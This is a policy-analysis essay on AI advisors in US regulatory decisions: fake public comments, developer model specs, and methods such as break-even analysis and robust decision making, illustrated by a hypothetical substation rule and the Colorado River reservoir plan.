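Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it. He describes bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale. AI could improve each of these and also make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

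The economist Broughel (2026) replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that the reasoning an agency displays may not be the reasoning it used. He thinks officials' incentives limit the quality of government more than a shortage of information does. If officials have already made a decision, a better tool only helps them write a better justification. He wants reforms that make agencies accountable for outcomes.

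In a short response, Caputo grants that more capable agencies may not be more accountable, and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he points out that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to check what agencies do. An agency that expected such checks might have an incentive to reason honestly.

For the substation rule, each of them is right about a different part of the analysis. An opponent with a capable model could quickly find an error in the discounting, an alternative the agency had overlooked, or a passage that contradicts the engineers' report. But checking could not show whether the agency chose 30% per step because of the evidence or because it wanted the rule to pass. Broughel's remedy has the same limit. After ten years, auditors could compare the rule's measured savings with the $300 million estimate, but they could not hold anyone accountable for a blackout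 that might come fifty years later.

Broughel is most persuasive on public comments. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in final rules. A detailed comment used to take time and often a lawyer's help, so a polished one suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. This also favoured large companies, some of which sent agencies huge amounts of technical material. AI removes most of that time and expense for everyone.

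He compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, an agency that can't tell informed comments from invented ones may discount them all, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Large-scale fabrication began before language models were widely used. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake.

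An example shows how this could affect speculative scenarios. Suppose ten engineers know of real dangers in the common design, and 1,000 other people want to stop the rule. If a scenario takes a week to write, all ten engineers and 2% of the others submit one, so the engineers write a third of the 30 scenarios. If it takes five minutes, all ten engineers and half of the others submit one, so the engineers write 2% of the 510 scenarios. If checking each scenario takes one working day, reviewers then need 510 days instead of 30 to be sure of reading everything the engineers sent.

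The agency cannot safely ignore these comments, because it has to answer significant ones. It could have its own model write 510 rebuttals, but then neither side's text would be worth much as evidence. Supporters can produce storm scenarios just as easily, so the number on each side is almost no guide to the risk. An original failure log or a test that others can repeat is still hard to fake, so it is a better guide to which scenarios deserve a day of staff time.

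### What developers tell their models

A model's developer also influences how an AI advisor handles such scenarios. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises these instructions around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic uses a longer statement of values and character, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which was published in January and plays a central part in training its Claude models.

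| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Account for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions | Weigh how likely harm is, given the plausible reasons for a request |
| Severity | Never help with the gravest harms, such as weapons of mass destruction | Weigh how bad the harm would be and how many people it would affect, with absolute bans on a few catastrophic acts |
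| Reversibility | Take extra care with actions that are hard to undo (2025 edition) | Weigh how reversible the harm would be |
| Uncertainty | Be truthful about what the model is uncertain about | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports |
| Contested policy | Be objective by default, but argue for one side on explicit request | Give balanced information, without false balance where the evidence is clear |

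Most of these instructions concern harm that the model might do or help someone else do. For example, Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse some requests even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer, because the possible harm is so great. This resembles the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, but the probability is about who might be sending the request, so it isn't a rule for weighing a one-in-a-million effect of a government's policy.

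The same document treats a model as less responsible for harm when it is a distant cause than when it contributes directly. That distinction makes sense for judging the model's own conduct, but it would be a mistake for a model to apply it when advising on the substation rule. The agency shouldn't give the blackout less weight just because the model is only remotely connected to it.

OpenAI's phrase "foreseeable consequences", as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, raises a question that US courts have faced for decades in environmental cases, which is how foreseeable a consequence must be to enter an analysis. An engineer can foresee a hidden flaw in equipment that every utility uses, but an admission threshold has to settle whether that possibility is foreseeable enough to include. Neither OpenAI's five values nor Anthropic's factors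 include a minimum probability, a time horizon, a discount rate or a rule for who bears the burden of proof.

OpenAI's guidance is more specific about who should decide. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying the model may raise "overlooked consequences" and help users reflect, but should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. An advisor following this guidance would tell the agency about the blackout, but would not quietly give future generations more weight than the agency's instructions do. This seems right for a public decision if the agency has settled how much weight future generations should get.

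In the 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. This rule could also mislead an advisor that applied it too widely. Doing nothing is usually safe for a model about to delete files, but it carries risks for an agency, such as the one in the storm scenario.

Balance is also hard to apply. If an advisor receives ten blackout scenarios and one storm scenario, it could give each scenario equal space, give each side equal space, or apply the same test of evidence to all eleven and discard those that fail. The first method favors whichever side submitted more scenarios. Only the third follows the evidence, but an advisor using any of them could call itself balanced. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases like this one.

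The 2025 edition of the Spec recommended that models express doubt in conversational language rather than as formal probabilities, except in scientific contexts or where numbers were especially relevant. An agency that wants a number should therefore ask for one.

Published instructions are also only a rough guide to how models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on compliance with the version of the Spec in force at the time. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how they should behave, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. But better compliance wouldn't settle whether to use 30% or 50% per step.

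### Whether AI changed a recommendation

If the agency rejects the substation rule and a leak shows that an AI advisor had recommended rejection, the leak alone can't show what the agency would have done without the advisor. The staff may have already favored rejection, or an official may have told the advisor which answer to support.

Comparisons over time don't settle this either. US agencies are repealing more rules as they adopt AI, but the administration also ordered them to repeal more rules. Agencies that adopt AI early probably differ from the others in budget, leadership and workload, so comparing the two groups has a similar flaw.

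An agency could learn more by randomly choosing which proposals its analysts may discuss with an AI advisor. If analysts reject 20% of proposals without AI and 30% with it, a study would need about 290 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than most agencies analyse in a year. An easier method is to have analysts record a recommendation before and after consulting the advisor. The agency could then count the reversals and read the prompts that came before them.

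The British test of Consult shows that a government can compare AI with its own staff when the task is sorting responses. If a recommendation depends on a sixty-year forecast, the same kind of comparison could show that the AI advisor had changed the analysts' minds, but not whether their new views were better.

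## Methods for recommending a policy without a trusted probability

An agency that distrusts every estimate of the blackout's probability, whether from an engineer or an AI advisor, can still calculate how high the probability would have to be to change the recommendation. It can also look for a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, or one that it can correct later. Each method still depends on someone's judgment, often about which futures to consider or how much harm is acceptable.

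### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis leaves the doubtful number blank and works backwards:

1. Add up the effects that the agency can measure.
2. Calculate the value of the doubtful quantity at which costs and benefits are equal.
3. Ask whether the evidence puts the true value above or below that point.

For the substation rule, the doubtful quantity is the probability of the blackout, so

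break-even probability = measured benefits ÷ present value of the loss.

| Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Break-even probability | Equivalent chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $30.5 billion | 0.98% | 31% |
| 3% | $17.0 billion | 1.77% | 36% |
| 7% | $1.7 billion | 17.4% | 65% |

At 3%, the 6.25% estimate reverses the recommendation, but the 0.81% estimate does not. The last column is probably the most useful to engineers, who can discuss whether the four steps average more or less than 36% without picturing a probability of 1.77%.

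The agency can use the same calculation if it includes the storm scenario, in which incompatible parts cause an equally large loss. If both disasters would occur in year 60 and the rule would prevent the whole storm loss, the rule fails only if the blackout is at least 1.77 percentage points more probable than the storm disaster.

The US Food and Drug Administration used break-even analysis for a 2015 rule that required food facilities to adopt risk-based safety controls. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) explains that outbreaks of foodborne illness are too sporadic to predict well. The agency therefore asked how much illness the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs. The method could be useful much more widely, since in one group of 30 major rules that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 11 lacked figures for costs or benefits.

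Someone still has to judge whether the true value is above or below the break-even point. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile only if an otter is worth less than $5,000, and we can't determine that by arithmetic. Sunstein's *Nonquantifiable* (2013) notes that the method is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the unknown. The engineers' range for the blackout, 0.16% to 6.25%, lies entirely below the break-even point at a 7% discount rate, so it is enough to decide the case at that rate. At 2% and 3%, the range includes the break-even point and so doesn't decide the case.

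An AI advisor in that position should not base its recommendation on a central estimate. At a 3% discount rate, the midpoint of the range, 3.2%, would lead it to reject the rule. The geometric mean, a common way to average numbers that differ by large factors, is 1.0%, which would lead it to recommend the rule. The recommendation would depend on a choice of average that few readers would notice.

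The advisor could instead write: "At a 3% discount rate, the rule fails if this blackout has a probability above about 1.8%. The engineers' estimates run from 0.16% to 6.25%, and we have found no evidence that narrows this range enough to decide." The advisor should then list the best evidence on each side, say which of the four steps further research could clarify, and state what the agency would do under each burden of proof. Officials should choose between those burdens, and the document should name the person who made the choice.

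### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which looks for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". It has five steps, which analysts usually repeat:

1. With the people affected, list the possible policies, the uncertain factors and the outcomes that matter, and build a model that connects them.
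2. Run each policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Compare policies that fail in different conditions.
5. Use what this reveals to design better policies, then test those.

Testing many futures matters because uncertainties can compound. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) criticises ordinary scenario analysis for exploring only a few futures and often changing one assumption at a time. In the substation case, an analyst who starts with 30% for every step and raises any one step to 50% gets a combined probability of 1.35%, so the rule always passes at a 3% discount rate. Raising any two steps to 50% gives 2.25%, and the rule fails.

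A small version of the method can include the compromise design, which standardises connections and spare parts but requires two independently designed control systems. Suppose the compromise is worth $200 million, a flaw in one of its control systems would cost $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and common parts would prevent the entire storm loss. The table gives present values in billions of dollars at a 3% discount rate, assuming any disaster happens in year 60.

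| Future | Adopt the rule | Reject it | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden flaw, no severe storm | +0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Hidden flaw | −16.7 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Severe storm | +0.3 | −17.0 | +0.2 |
| Both | −16.7 | −17.0 | −3.2 |

If "acceptable" means losing no more than $5 billion, the compromise is acceptable in all four futures and each of the other options in only two. If it means losing nothing, every option is acceptable in two futures, so the method doesn't separate them. An analyst who forgot about storms would have only the first two rows of the table, and rejecting the rule would look perfectly safe. Even without probabilities, the result depends on which futures the analyst includes and where they set the limit.

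### The Colorado River plan

The US government used this approach for the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. Many of the operating rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental study for new rules, explains why the agency changed its method. The probability forecasts in earlier plans had not conveyed the real risks, and relying on them had contributed to weak protection against the drought that began in 2000.

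The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the January draft, describes the procedure. DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty. Analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures, and simulated every option in each. They worked with specialists to set goals for fish, hydropower, water deliveries and other matters. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, because its dam cannot produce power below 3,490 feet. An option's robustness is the percentage of futures in which it meets a given goal.

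The table shows results from the final study for 2027 to 2039. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.

| Option | Largest yearly cut in deliveries, million acre-feet | Lake Powell always above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead always above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% |
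| Supply Driven, cuts shared in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |
| Preferred Alternative | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |

The government chose the Preferred Alternative, which is far from the most robust option for Lake Powell. The Bureau of Reclamation defends it as a balance between protecting the dams and limiting cuts to water users. This kind of argument is reasonable, but the robustness scores can't show whether 58% is enough.

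The analysts also used a program to find the river flow at which each option starts to fail. Under the Preferred Alternative, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once in ten years if the river's flow averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less. The driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million, although estimates for 2026 suggest that the latest ten years will average about 11.5 million. This threshold is more useful than a percentage alone because people who disagree about the climate can each compare it with the flow they expect.

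In comments on the draft, outside experts Castle, Fleck and colleagues said they were especially impressed by this analysis of uncertainty. The Bureau of Reclamation also put a version of the model online, and by November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had designed 356 strategies. According to the agency, the tool played a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility option, but nobody can say whether the final decision would have been different without it.

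### Judgments inside the robustness scores

The method's designers warn against reading a robustness score, such as 58%, as a probability. But the final study makes two judgments of probability. It says that the higher the percentage, the "more likely" Lake Powell is to stay above the level needed to generate power. It also calls the Preferred Alternative "reasonably unlikely" to fail in the next ten years, because flows low enough to cause failure have never occurred.

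Counting each future once has much the same effect as treating them as equally probable. Suppose an analyst tests 50 wet futures and 50 dry ones. Option A succeeds in all the wet futures and 10 of the dry ones, for a score of 60%. Option B succeeds in 34 wet and 36 dry futures, for 70%. With only 25 dry futures and the same success rates, A would score 73% and B 69%. The ranking reverses even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the options or the climate.

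The choice of goal matters as much. The Supply Driven option with proportional cuts scores best for Lake Mead but among the worse for Lake Powell. If success is required in every month, one month slightly below 3,500 feet also counts the same as ten years far below it.

People who bear the cuts have disputed what the study measured. AMWUA, which represents city water providers around Phoenix, complains in *Unexamined Risks* that the draft did not discuss what the cuts would do to those cities. In *State of Arizona Comments on the Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations* (2026), the Arizona Department of Water Resources found "serious legal and analytical defects" in every option in the draft. Arizona has an obvious interest in the outcome, but AMWUA's complaint points to a real weakness of the method, because an effect cannot lower an option's score if no goal covers it.

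### Adaptive policies

An adaptive policy includes instructions for changing it. The agency chooses signs to watch, sets a trigger value for each, decides what it will do when a trigger is reached, and fixes dates for review. An earlier study of the Colorado, done in 2012 with RAND's help, simulated such policies in thousands of futures. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two lakes and the river's flow over the previous five years. If they were too low, the manager started the next measure on a list, such as recycling wastewater. A 2015 follow-up found that more sensitive triggers prevented more failures but widened the range of possible costs.

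The new Colorado plan is adaptive in a looser sense. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), the government adopted a ten-year framework on 21 August 2026 that sets detailed rules for only the first two years. The government expects to write new rules about every two years after that, within fixed limits.

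This flexibility can also postpone a hard decision. SEJ's *Interior Posts Colorado River Plan With ‘Draconian’ Cuts For Arizona* (2026) quotes a news report that the plan divides the fight over water into smaller ones without resolving any of the basic disputes. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, calls the approach cautious but warns that it may still lead to a legal battle. Under the first rules, Arizona's cuts grow by 48% to 760,000 acre-feet a year, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Flexibility also makes a policy harder to evaluate in advance. The later rules do not exist yet, so the analysts simulated a stand-in, and the 58% score applies to that stand-in.

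For the substation rule, the agency can count the companies that still make rival designs and the engineers trained on them, since nobody can see a hidden flaw. It could require utilities to buy some equipment from those companies whenever only two are left. If each step has a 50% chance without this trigger, the scenario's probability is 6.25%. To bring that down to the break-even point of 1.77%, the trigger would have to save the rival designs in about 72% of the cases where they would otherwise disappear. That is still an estimate, and it ignores the cost of the extra purchases. But other industries have tried to keep second suppliers in business, so the agency could at least look at how often they succeeded.

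### Keeping options open

The agency could use real options analysis, which Freeman and Groom recommend for irreversible changes, to judge whether a second substation design is worth its cost. It would calculate the option value by estimating how much a later switch to that design would save and multiplying that by the chance that a warning comes in time.

Suppose a second design costs $10 million a year to keep in production for twenty years, which is $149 million in present value at 3%. If a flaw shows itself in time, utilities can switch at a cost of $2 billion in present value and avoid the $17 billion loss. If half of all dangerous flaws show themselves in time, the option is worth

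probability of the blackout × 50% × $15 billion.

That comes to about $470 million if the probability of the blackout is 6.25%, and $61 million if it is 0.81%. The agency should pay for the second design only if the probability is above about 2%. Even then, rejecting the rule may be better. At 6.25%, for example, the option only reduces the rule's net loss from about $760 million to $440 million.

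The calculation therefore replaces one break-even point with another and also requires a guess at the chance of a timely warning. In the objector's story, the flaw goes unnoticed for decades, and the option is worthless if the blackout is the first warning. Nor is the argument a general case for delay, because standardising may become harder if utilities keep buying incompatible equipment while the agency waits.

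### Gathering information before acting

Information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. To estimate its value, an analyst works out the best decision now, then the best decision after each possible result of a study, and compares the expected outcomes.

Suppose the agency considers 6.25% and 0.81% equally credible. The average is 3.5%, so it would reject the rule. If a study revealed which figure was right, the agency would adopt the rule half the time, gaining $163 million over rejection. The study is therefore worth up to $81 million, or about $77 million if it delays the rule by two years. But if the agency gave 90% of the weight to the higher figure, the study would be worth only $16 million. Calculating the value of information thus requires the kind of probability that the agency doesn't trust.

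No study could reveal the blackout's probability perfectly. Predictions can be hard to improve even with heavy investment. The Bureau of Reclamation, for example, began investing heavily in better predictions of the Colorado River's flow in 2004, and reports only limited improvement more than twenty years later. Research on a single step of the blackout scenario may be a better use of money. If tests showed that barriers between regions usually contain a failure, the chance of the fourth step might fall from 50% to 10%. The whole scenario's probability would then be 1.25%, even with 50% for each of the other three steps, and the rule would pass at a 3% discount rate.

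### Evidence grades and reporting formats

Analysts also have to decide how to present a measured saving and a speculative disaster in the same document. GRADE, a system widely used in medicine, rates the certainty of evidence for an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or evidence drawn from a different kind of case. They can also raise it, for instance if the effect is very large.

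The UN climate panel rates confidence separately from likelihood. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. "Very unlikely" means 0% to 10%, which includes both 0.81% and 6.25%, so an agency that used the term for the blackout would hide the difference on which its recommendation depends.

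An agency could borrow from both systems and print a table like this one, with present values at 3%.

| Effect of the rule | Size if it happens | Certainty of the evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment and maintenance | $300 million gain | Moderate | Include in the total |
| Blackout from a shared flaw | $17 billion loss | Very low | Report the break-even probability |
| Avoided blackout after a storm | $17 billion gain | Very low | Report the break-even probability |

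The ratings here are only illustrations, and two reviewers could disagree about them. A busy official may also read only the total, which would give both disasters a weight of zero. Printing the break-even probability directly below the total would make the disasters harder to overlook.

Most research on these formats tests whether people understand them and gives little evidence about whether they improve policy decisions. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, readers took the climate panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced this error. World Health Organization committees have often made strong recommendations despite low evidence grades. A 2014 review found that more than half of the strong recommendations in the organization's guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some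 of these may have been justified, since doctors sometimes have to act on weak evidence when a patient's life is at stake.

Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes a format for expressing ignorance as a number. Each outcome gets a plausibility score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. Ignorance is 1 minus the highest score. In Knight's urn example, the person who had counted the balls could give both colours a score of 1, so their ignorance would be 0. The person who knew only that the urn contained both colours could give each a score of 0.4, so their ignorance would be 0.6.

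For the blackout, an advisor might give "no blackout" 0.7 and "blackout" 0.3, and so report an ignorance of 0.3. Reporting ignorance is more honest than giving a bare percentage. However, Lawson demonstrates the format with invented weather forecasts, and checking the scores his way requires knowing what happened. An advisor could give almost any ignorance score for an event in year 60, and nobody could show it was wrong.

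### Language models as model builders

Robust decision making takes a lot of work before the first simulation, because someone has to turn people's descriptions of a problem into equations. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could do this. They gave it a description of a town that pollutes a lake, and both a full and a brief description of a company that sells wind power. ChatGPT had to identify the parts of the problem, add the viewpoints of different groups, combine everything into one model and write the program.

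The model succeeded in every case after a few corrections, but some of its errors were serious. In the lake problem, it got the random inflow of pollution wrong and miscalculated the level at which the damage becomes hard to reverse. An analyst who hadn't tested the program would have simulated hundreds of futures with the wrong threshold. The model also identified none of the eight deep uncertainties on the researchers' list when first given the brief description of the power market.

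The researchers judged the model by whether it reproduced a problem they had already defined. When it suggested that some supposedly constant features of the power market might shift over the long term, they counted the suggestion as a mistake and had it removed. That was fair for their test, but in a real policy study it might have been the most valuable suggestion. A test based on a known answer can't show whether a language model would identify an uncertainty that the experts had missed.

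*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using language models in place of a panel of experts. Simulated experts could quickly suggest more futures for the substation rule, but experts simulated by one model may all overlook the same future. An agency could ask its own engineers to list futures first, then add the model's suggestions and record the source of each one. It should also rerun the analysis without the model's futures, because a robustness score would count every variation on the same blackout as a separate future.
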